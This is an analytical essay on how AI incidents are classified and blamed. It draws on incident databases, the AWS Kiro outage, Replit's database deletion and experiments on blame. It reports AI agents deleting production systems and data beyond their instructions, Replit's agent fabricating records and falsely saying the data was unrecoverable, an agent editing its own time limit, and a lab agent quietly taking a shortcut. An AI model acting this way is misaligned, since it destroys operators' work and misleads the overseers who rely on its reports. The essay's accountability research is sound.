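Press coverage adds its own biases. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few less spectacular ones, such as integration harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A count of recorded incidents also can't separate the three factors they say it depends on: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often each use does harm.

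It is hard to say whether press coverage shifts recorded blame toward humans or toward AI. Headlines about rogue chatbots and about criminals using deepfakes both attract readers. Journalists may also not know whether anyone reviewed an AI system's output, and a coder can't blame a reviewer the article doesn't mention.

### How far coders agree

MIT's tracker relies on language models to classify incidents, and its researchers wanted to know whether the models do this as consistently as people. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents under five schemes, using only the reports in the database. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single answer for each code, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight language models.

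Before this discussion, the two reviewers often disagreed. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the models initially did worse than chance on the level of risk. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers' final answers on all five schemes at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

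All eight models passed that test for the causal scheme, but this is limited evidence of agreement on the Entity field because the researchers combined its scores with those for Intent and Timing. In the full database, 97% of incidents have the same Timing code, "post-deployment", so a model could do well on Timing by giving that answer every time. The combined score could therefore be high even if agreement was much weaker on whether a person or the AI was the main cause.

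The test also covered only ten incidents, so for schemes with one code per incident, a single changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The researchers used the same ten incidents to improve their instructions and then to test them, and they plan to check the results on others. They also plan to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could change the split between AI and humans even without new incidents.

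The pilot let the models choose only one category in each scheme. The researchers suggest having them rate the relevance of every category instead. In the English-test case, both "AI" and "human" could then get high ratings, and readers would at least see that the choice was close.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, only 47 of them from the AI Incident Database, and coded them by hand. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the "proximal mechanism most directly implicated in the reported harm". If a report described several failures, they chose the most proximal. Of these schemes, this one is worded most like a last-actor rule.

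| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the kinds of harm to children that people document most often. This is plausible, and their examples support it. The 15% doesn't estimate how many incidents a better model would have prevented, because if a model produced something harmful and a company had also failed to restrict its use by children, the coders could choose only one of these failures. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their counts leave out the other failures that contributed to an incident.

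Even the word "proximal" does not determine which failure to choose. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure of the AI. They listed the lack of a human check before the armed response as a contributing failure, which they did not count in their totals. Yet the missing check came after the detector's error, and they write that the severity came from the procedure around the detector. A strict last-actor rule would have put this incident in a different row of the table.

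Two coders independently classified 150 of the incidents, chosen at random. Their agreement about the primary failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual convention, 0.67 is just high enough for tentative conclusions, and firm ones require a score above 0.80. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

The table's totals may be somewhat more reliable than this figure suggests. Coders had the most trouble telling violations of social norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each of these pairs falls within a single row, so confusing the two would not change the row's total.

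### Why agreement is not enough

Coders who apply a rule in the same way will agree, but the rule may still fail to identify causes. For example, the hospital's safety officers could agree on every form and still not know how often the AI was wrong.

Coders can also agree because they have read the same mistaken news report. MIT's reviewers could not use outside information, which made the comparison with the models fair. But if a report leaves out a human reviewer involved in the incident or misstates what the software did, people and models will probably make the same mistake, even when they code the report carefully.

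ETS had this problem too. It relied on two listeners agreeing that the voices on two recordings matched. Even if they were right, the match could not show that the recording belonged to the candidate. Only a reliable record linking each person to each file could have shown that, and the recordings carried no data about when or where they were made.

Testing whether the codes are valid would require a better source than the one the coders used. Researchers could code incidents from the first news reports, then compare the codes with the findings of later, in-depth official investigations. These incidents would not be typical, since officials mostly investigate serious harm, but the comparison would show which kinds of failure early reports tend to miss.

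### Records that keep more of the chain

One alternative is to ask several narrower questions instead of who was the main cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and September 2026, and each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Separate fields cover how the event began, how independently the AI was acting, what safeguards existed, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

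The causal-role field has four possible values:

| Causal role | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target of an attack or exposure | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Somebody only got the AI to produce a response | 2 | 0 |

A record still has only one role, but the role describes what happened without assigning fault. If the hospital's dosing system used generative AI, the registry would probably record the pharmacist's case as "a person acted on the AI's output". The autonomy field would show that the AI could only make recommendations. The registry would leave out the English-test case because it excludes ordinary classifiers that decide eligibility.

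Harm occurred in 86% of the records in which a person acted on the AI's output and in 33% of those in which an agent acted. This difference does not show that human involvement is more dangerous, because the registry includes many weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone was hurt. Only 5 of the 285 records from such research and disclosures involved real harm. But when a person follows bad advice from a chatbot, the event usually becomes public because somebody suffered.

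Among generative systems that acted as agents, 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those for assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn that this difference does not show that greater autonomy causes more harm, because the two groups' records came from different kinds of sources and nobody knows how many systems of each kind were in use.

Kumar and colleagues' most useful addition is a flag for records where the causal role is debatable. Coders applied it to 113 of the 487 records, or 23%. Excluding these records barely changed the share of agent actions that involved real harm, which fell from 33% to 32%. When Kumar and colleagues instead reassigned them to make the share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

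MIT's Entity field has no such flag, but the same arithmetic can show how much debatable codes might affect its results. Suppose 23% of its codes, or about 229 of the 988 incidents, were also debatable. If all of these were coded as AI but belonged elsewhere, the AI share would fall from 71% to 48%. If all of them were coded as something else but should have been AI, it would rise to 94%. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since the doubtful codes are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But reporting a range would discourage people from treating 71% as a measurement.

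One person assigned or settled the registry's initial labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked them, so nobody has measured how well independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

Extra fields also can't supply facts that nobody reported. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't include how the safeguards performed. The registry lists this as "unknown", so readers can see that it is unresolved whether a person or a safety system should have stopped the agent. The agent's logs could sometimes show this, but companies seldom publish them.

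## The Amazon outage blamed on user error

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. Engineers had let an AI agent make changes to it. Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, while the company blamed "user error". Amazon's review of the outage is internal, so outsiders have to rely on anonymous employees and the company's short public statements.

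### What each side accepts

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, part of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and both uses and sells. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report, which relied on four people familiar with the outage. They said Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that was normally required for such changes.

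Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved, and that somebody had too much access. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its public statement, Amazon called the interruption brief and "extremely limited", saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. These details help show how serious the outage was, but they don't explain what caused it.

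The dispute is mainly about the cause. Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured access role, said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and called AI's involvement "a coincidence". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

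The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in the company.

It is unclear whether anybody approved the deletion. Amazon told CRN that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). But Amazon did not say whether the engineer had kept that setting or had approved this step. An engineer who approved it would have acted last, like the hospital's pharmacist. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion.

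If the agent acted last, a last-actor rule would assign the outage to AI. Amazon traced the outage to an earlier mistake in setting permissions, and so assigned it to a person.

### The argument from permissions

Amazon's argument is stronger than the phrase "user error" suggests. An agent can do only what its credentials allow. If the role Kiro used had not permitted deleting a live environment, or if a second engineer had needed to approve the command, the deletion would have failed. Engineers can inspect and test a role in advance, but they can't list everything an agent might choose to do. The role was also dangerous before Kiro used it, because a tired engineer or a faulty script could have done the same damage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, the live systems that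 customers use, and that such access needs peer review, "AI or not".

However, even if a person could have made the same mistake, a person may have been less likely to make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer fixing faults would delete a live environment once in 100,000 tasks and an agent would do so once in 1,000. If each does 10,000 tasks with the same overly broad permissions, the expected number of deletions is 0.1 for the engineer and 10 for the agent, so the same permissions carry a hundred times the risk when the agent has them.

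Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is the right kind of reply because it is about how often mistakes happen. To support it, Amazon would have to publish errors per task for engineers and agents with similar access doing similar work, much as Waymo publishes crashes per mile.

An agent also differs from a script in that it chooses its own actions. If a script deletes an environment, somebody wrote the command to delete it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgment about how to carry out a task. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault delegates both.

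The agent may then use its permissions in ways the engineer never considered. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, makes a similar argument about Kiro. Amazon's engineers had authorised it to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting a production environment was the right repair.

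A case at the company PocketOS supports both arguments. During a routine task in a test environment, a coding agent used an access token that somebody had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete live data, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented this. But an engineer might have used the same token for years without deleting anything, and one who did delete the data would probably have taken longer than nine seconds.

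The Cost Explorer outage probably required both the excessive permissions and the agent's choice. If so, the but-for test counts both as causes. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage. But calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" implies that using an agent made the outage no more likely, and the argument from permissions does not show that.

### When Replit's agent deleted a database

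Five months before the Cost Explorer outage, another company's agent had done something similar, and most people blamed the agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a platform for building software by describing it. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It had also made up about 4,000 user records, and it falsely told Lemkin that the deleted data could not be recovered.

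Several news outlets ran headlines saying an AI had "gone rogue" or lied. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable, and the company promised to compensate Lemkin. The Stack, however, considered the affair a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent when it said the data was lost.

Amazon's argument about permissions would also apply to Replit. The platform used the same database for previews, testing and live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent working on a prototype could destroy real records. Masad's remedy was to separate the databases, which he said would prevent such a deletion "categorically". The new system also restricts the agent to the development database by default, according to SaaStr. Replit therefore fixed the access problem that Amazon would have called the cause, even though the public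 explanation was that the agent had disobeyed.

News reports also quoted the agent's statement that it had deleted the database without permission, but this added little to the evidence. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation of its behaviour is a poor substitute for an audit, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Replit's agent had already given Lemkin false information about recovering the data. The deletion itself and his earlier instructions are much better evidence that the agent did something Lemkin had forbidden.

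### Why the labels differ

In both cases, somebody had given an AI agent too much access, and the agent then apparently made the destructive choice. The order of events therefore cannot explain why Amazon blamed a person while Replit acknowledged that its agent had done something unacceptable.

The evidence explains part of the difference. Replit's agent broke Lemkin's explicit instruction to change nothing, and he described what happened in public posts. Amazon's engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and their exact instructions are not public, so Kiro may not have broken any rule. If judgments of wrongdoing influence judgments of cause, as Knobe and Shapiro found, people would be quicker to see Replit's agent as the cause, even if both agents contributed equally to the damage.

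Who told the story probably also affected who was blamed. Lemkin was a customer, and Replit could not easily blame him for an action he had forbidden. Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer, ran the service and wrote the only official account. GeekWire notes that Amazon also sells such agents, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome to the company.

The employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* may have had motives of their own. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking staff adoption. Amazon had also laid off roughly 30,000 corporate workers since October. None of this makes either account false, but both come from people with something at stake, and nobody independent has published an investigation.

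A later incident helps to test the effect of authorship because the order was reversed, with the AI acting first and the person second. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which lasted about six hours. In a second public rebuttal of the *Financial Times*, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this "user error" and said the cause was "unrelated to AI".

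| Incident | Earliest known failure | Last failure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Test and live data shared a database | Agent deleted the database | Called the incident unacceptable |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Access role was too broad | Agent deleted the environment, according to employees | Blamed user error |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Internal wiki was out of date | Engineer followed the AI tool's advice | Blamed user error |

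Amazon blamed the human mistake that came before the AI's action in December and the one that came after it in March. Under a last-actor rule, it would have blamed the AI in December and the engineer in March. It would have blamed people both times under a first-failure rule, but in March that would have meant whoever left the wiki out of date instead of the engineer.

Amazon's two labels would be consistent if the company believed that people are always responsible for the tools they use. That view is defensible, since an AI system has no legal or moral duties. But a company with that view would report "user error" no matter how unreliable its agents were, so the label can't be evidence that Kiro works well.

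Amazon does sometimes blame software. In October 2025, it attributed a much larger, 15-hour outage to a bug that made its automation software behave in a way its programmers did not intend. An agent that deletes an environment while staying within its permissions may have no comparable fault, just as the autopilots Elish describes could contribute to a crash without officially malfunctioning. Amazon may have applied this distinction honestly, but it also had less reason to protect its automation software than a product it was promoting.

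Internal records may not settle such questions either. The *Financial Times* reported that a document prepared for an Amazon meeting in March originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting and that the newspaper had seen both versions. That person may have been correcting a mistake, which would fit Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI, or may have been hiding a problem. Either way, someone classifying the incidents from the final version would find no mention of AI as a factor.

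Amazon blamed user error, but the MIT classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists "AI" as the main cause of the Cost Explorer outage and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The Replit record, *Incident 1152*, has the same codes, and software assigned them in both cases. Amazon's denial was one of the five reports attached to the Cost Explorer record, but most of the others had headlines blaming Kiro. Since the cause field reflects how reports present an incident, "AI" is a reasonable entry even if Amazon's account is correct.

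A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also classified the outage automatically. Its AI-written entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the harm directly to the AI's malfunction. The entry also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", a disputed description, although the *Financial Times* had reported that engineers allowed the agent to make them.

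### Coding the interaction instead

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify incidents by what went wrong between the people and the AI, so someone classifying the outage does not have to choose between blaming the engineer and blaming the agent. They sorted 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, into 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. When two coders independently classified a fifth of the incidents, their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

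Wang and colleagues classify the Cost Explorer outage as "overextension of delegated authority", meaning that permissions granted for one purpose carried over into other activities. By their account, AWS normally required two people to approve production changes. Kiro inherited both the engineer's access and the engineer's place in that process, so the safeguard depended on a person who was no longer making the decision. Someone classifying the outage can use this category without first deciding whether Kiro's choice or the engineer's access was the "real" cause.

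They code the Replit deletion as "insufficient control". Lemkin had a rule but no way to enforce it, because he typed the freeze into the same chat as his other instructions. The agent could treat it as one more request to weigh against the rest, so clearer wording would not have helped. This supports Amazon's view that permissions matter more than instructions, but it also shows why an agent's designers have to provide usable limits.

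Wang and colleagues included an incident only if the failure arose in the interaction between an agent and people, so their collection cannot show how often interaction is the main problem. They also treat the facts of the Kiro case as settled. They write that the agent bypassed the two-person rule, but according to The Decoder's summary, the engineers did not need a second approval. If the rule did not apply to those engineers, the agent did not bypass it, and the gap was in Amazon's process.

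Wang and colleagues also argue that people can still be responsible for an interaction failure, and they assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the deployment. For Cost Explorer, that includes the people who decided that an agent should inherit an engineer's permissions. Calling the outage "user error" or "AI error" draws attention to the engineer or to Kiro and leaves out that decision.

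Passi and Singh explain that to oversee the agent properly, an engineer would have needed to know what it could do, see what it was doing, control its actions, and have enough time to intervene. If one of these conditions is missing, the others can be useless. For example, if the engineer did not know that the role allowed Kiro to delete a live environment, a request for approval might have looked routine. Passi and Singh argue that without these conditions, users risk becoming moral crumple zones.

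Their own evidence comes mainly from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers tested agents on ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and by luck its answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. A laboratory is very different from a cloud company, but the example shows that an agent's method can be wrong even when its result looks fine. If Kiro had rebuilt the environment without an interruption, perhaps nobody would have questioned the deletion.

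Reviewing an agent's work can also be laborious. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They want organisations that deploy agents to provide for independent review and access to the relevant records after an incident. That would help with disputes like Amazon's, where the company that built and deployed the agent also controls the records.

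### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, staff training, and other unspecified safeguards. The Decoder thought these measures were hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That inference is weak because peer review is a common remedy for human mistakes and could stop a bad command from an engineer as well as from an agent. But the measures suggest that Amazon saw a problem beyond one person's carelessness, since it could otherwise have corrected one role and spoken to one engineer. By changing the process for everyone, it treated the missing review as a latent condition.

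Peer review also has a colleague act after the agent, so a last-actor rule will count any bad change the colleague approves as a human failure, as with the doses the pharmacists approved.

Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance in response to the March incidents. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, had written to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. Yet Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Both statements could be true if the added friction applies to all changes, or takes some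 form other than approval.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an August 2026 post by a developer on the Kiro team, describes a more cautious way of using an agent. The agent investigates alarms on Kiro's own service with read-only access to the AWS accounts. About 97% of its tool calls only read information, and engineers decide what to do about its findings. Somarouthu does not present this as a response to the Cost Explorer outage, and the post also promotes Kiro, so it is only weak evidence of what Amazon learned. But the design suits both sides of the argument about permissions, because the agent can use its judgment but cannot delete the systems it examines. A wrong diagnosis could still do harm if an engineer acted on it, as the engineer in March acted on wrong advice.

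## Experiments on whom people blame when a person and a machine both err

Amazon and its employees both had a stake in how the Cost Explorer outage was explained. Psychologists have asked people with no stake to read short stories in which a person and a machine both fail, then rate how much each contributed to the harm. When a person reviews a machine's work, that person is usually also the last to act, so people might blame the reviewer for being the human or for acting last. Researchers can separate these two factors in a story, but they are seldom separate in real incidents.

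### Why later events look like causes

Suppose a hospital computer releases a drug order at noon only if two people have ticked a box. Ann ticks it at ten, Ben ticks it at eleven, and the order harms a patient. People tend to see Ben's tick as the cause. If one tick had been enough, they would tend to pick Ann's. Paul Henne and colleagues found this pattern in 2021 in five experiments that used other stories and had 5,507 participants.

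They explain both results by how people decide what caused an outcome. People imagine events going differently, and they more readily change a recent event than an earlier one. If the order needs both ticks, it would not have gone out without Ben's, so Ben seems to have made the difference. If it needs only one, it would have gone out without Ben's, so the outcome seems to depend on Ann.

*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* (Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, 2025) uses a model that quantifies this idea by measuring how closely an event correlates with the outcome across the alternatives people imagine. As an invented example, suppose somebody imagines Ben's tick missing half of the time and Ann's a tenth of the time. When the order needs both ticks, the correlation is 0.90 for Ben and 0.30 for Ann. When either tick is enough, it is 0.23 for Ben and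 0.69 for Ann.

Henne's experiments also tested the explanation by asking some participants to imagine a particular event going differently. The effect of order weakened when they imagined a change to the earlier event and strengthened when they imagined a change to the later one. This suggests that what people imagine influences their judgment.

A wrong dose harms the patient only if the pharmacist approves it, just as the order needed both ticks to go through. So a safety officer who had never heard of a last-actor rule might still feel that the pharmacist caused the harm.

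The 2025 paper deals with a harder case, in which somebody disables a safeguard. Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package arrives. Two other researchers, Thanawala and Erb, had varied the order of these events. Participants saw Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, but they saw Anna as the greater cause when Clara unplugged the scanner before Anna put the package on the belt. Uber likewise switched off Volvo's emergency braking before the Tempe trip, so people may tend to overlook that decision for the same reason.

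A simple preference for later events can't explain all of the results. When Anna acted first, Clara second and Brad last, participants still favoured Anna, although Clara had acted after her. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people imagine Brad, the last to act, leaving the scanner off, in which case it doesn't matter what Clara did. Their model correctly predicts this result, while a rival model with a simple bias towards recent events does not. But their model's overall advantage is modest, about one and a half times its standard error, and it comes from a reanalysis of the earlier data, not a new experiment.

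The preference for late causes also depends on the topic. In *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, Cheung, Leone and colleagues gave 109 Americans stories in which a slow process and a later, sudden event both contributed to an outcome. In stories about environmental damage, participants rated the sudden event as more of a cause, by 5.45 to 4.53 on a seven-point scale. In stories about physical health, they favoured the slow process, such as a long habit of exercising or not exercising. People may therefore notice a long-standing weakness when they already think of a problem as something that builds up. Probably few people see a badly designed admission form as that kind of problem.

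### Blaming the human or blaming the last actor

The best-known experiments on people and machines separate these two explanations. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) described cars with two drivers, each a person or a machine. One drove, while the other monitored and could override. In the "missed intervention" stories, both made a mistake: the one driving stayed on course towards a pedestrian, and the one monitoring failed to swerve. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death.

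The table gives the effects on these ratings of being human and of being the second driver, estimated separately.

| Study | Participants | Story | Effect of being human | Effect of acting last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Every pairing of person and machine | +16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 382 | One person, one machine | +17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3 | 389 | As in 2, but the choice was between one death and five | +3.6 | +1.7 |
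| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | +10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | As in 4, with a representative US sample | +2.6 | +1.4 |

People blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but acting last had no consistent effect on blame. In the second study, the driver who acted last received clearly less blame. So people blamed a human backup driver more than the car mainly because the driver was human.

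The machine also received less blame when it had a human partner. In the first study, a machine driver received a blame score of 68 when the other driver was also a machine and 57 when its monitor was human. A machine monitoring a human driver scored 53. The machine behaved identically in all three cases.

Awad and Levine conclude that juries could be too lenient towards carmakers when driver and car both err. Their fifth study supports this only weakly. It used the same articles as the fourth but replaced volunteers from an online work platform with a representative sample, and the human's extra blame fell from 10.7 points to 2.6. A gap that small might disappear after a jury heard several days of evidence.

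When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver much more than the other, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first two studies, making the mistake added about 60 points to a driver's blame rating, while being human made little difference. A preference for blaming people can therefore affect judgments most in shared failures, which are also the cases least suited to a field that allows only one cause.

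Avery tested whom people blame when a machine hands control to a person just before the harm. In his first study, 30 jury-eligible Americans read 16 reports of crashes that followed such a handover. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) through 50 (both equally) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5. It was about the same when the top of the scale was the AI's developers instead of the AI, and 15.4 when it was the company.

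Some of this may be reasonable, because in some of the reports the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more before crashing. But the average stayed below 28 for all 16 reports, including those in which the driver crashed almost immediately after taking the wheel. Since a person was always the last to act, this study can't show whether participants blamed the driver for being human or for being last.

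In a later study, 130 people divided blame between a judge and an expert adviser. The adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant in a case where $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The judge followed the recommendation, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. The adviser was an AI for half of the participants and a person for the other half. On a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI adviser and 46.8 with the human one, which was not reliably different from an equal split. The judge acted last in both versions, so the order of events can't explain why participants blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI.

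*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports the same pattern in other human-AI teams. Across four studies, 1,801 participants gave a person more responsibility for a shared mistake when the person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that person, though one might expect them to blame the machine in that case. The paper attributes this to people seeing the AI as constrained and the human as free to act otherwise.

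Avery suggests instead that people hesitate to fault something they don't consider capable of morality. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human adviser at 50 and the AI at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to the parties they rated higher. But his analysis pooled all three parties, so the correlation may partly reflect the AI's low scores on both measures.

He asked 35 people fourteen questions about a crash, including who was at fault, who was the proximate cause, who was the factual cause, who deserved the blame and who should be liable. The answers were almost the same across these questions. This may be his most useful result for incident forms, because it suggests that changing "fault" to "cause" on a form will not make people answer a different question. The sample was too small, however, to rule out modest differences.

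### When people blame the machine more

By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) lists several studies in which people held the AI more responsible than the human, including work on self-driving cars by Franklin and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues. It also mentions a healthcare study that found little difference and a farming study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision.

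Their experiments help explain the conflict. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses. The researchers then varied how much the user specified and, in another experiment, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out.

| Story | Who acted last | Person's rating as cause | AI's rating as cause |
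|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | AI | 51 | 80 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | Person | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | Person | 92 | 25 |

The last actor had the higher rating in three of the four stories. The exception was the AI that followed an order to hack, which participants apparently saw as the user's tool. They did not make the same allowance for a person who followed that order. When the instruction was innocent, participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. Even then, a person who chose to hack scored higher than an AI that made the same choice, and a person who had only asked for money scored higher than an AI that had done so.

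How much freedom the machine had therefore seems to matter more than its place in the sequence. Avery's bail adviser could only make recommendations, which the judge could reject, while the hacking AI chose an illegal method without asking anybody. More freedom than that made little difference. An AI that also set its own goal of gaining power, then hacked the banks to pursue it, scored 78, about the same as one that chose only the method.

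This fits the public reaction to Replit's agent, which also seemed to have made its own choice. But the stories describe deliberate crimes, while most failures in oversight loops are mistakes, so the figures are not a reliable basis for predicting how people would judge a pharmacist who missed an overdose.

The studies also make different comparisons. Awad and Levine compared two parties who had both failed in the same crash, which shows how people divide blame between them. A researcher can instead tell one group that a human driver caused a crash and another group that a machine caused the same crash, then compare the ratings to see whether people hold machines to a stricter standard. Somebody could expect more of machines and still think, after a joint failure, that the person should have known better.

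### How the answer options change the result

Participants can blame only the parties that a researcher asks about. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much of a cause as the AI that did the hacking. Ratings of the user fell, but those of the AI hardly changed.

The researchers also split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so adding a component did not force them to lower the user's rating. The two ratings come from different experiments with separate participants, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a form that lists "model", "software tool" and "user" will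 make users look less responsible than one that lists "AI" and "user".

Courts also limit the options, because an AI system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the AI's share of the fault goes. Each of 199 American mock jurors read two of four stories about generative AI, such as an assistant that deleted business data or a scam that used a cloned voice. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

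About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first".

Three jurors initially gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, each assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
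|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second divided it among the company, the victim and the user in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved all of it, plus some of the company's share, to the victim and the user.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company. That figure includes jurors who only rescaled, like the second juror. The better measure of a real shift is the 27% who moved extra blame onto the user or victim beyond rescaling. Even that may be a little high, because every juror received the same instruction, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers simply because they were answering again.

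Before dividing fault, the jurors had answered questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these duties and abilities received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the same shares at random would have produced this result in about 58%. Lay judgments can therefore reflect factors that matter to responsibility.

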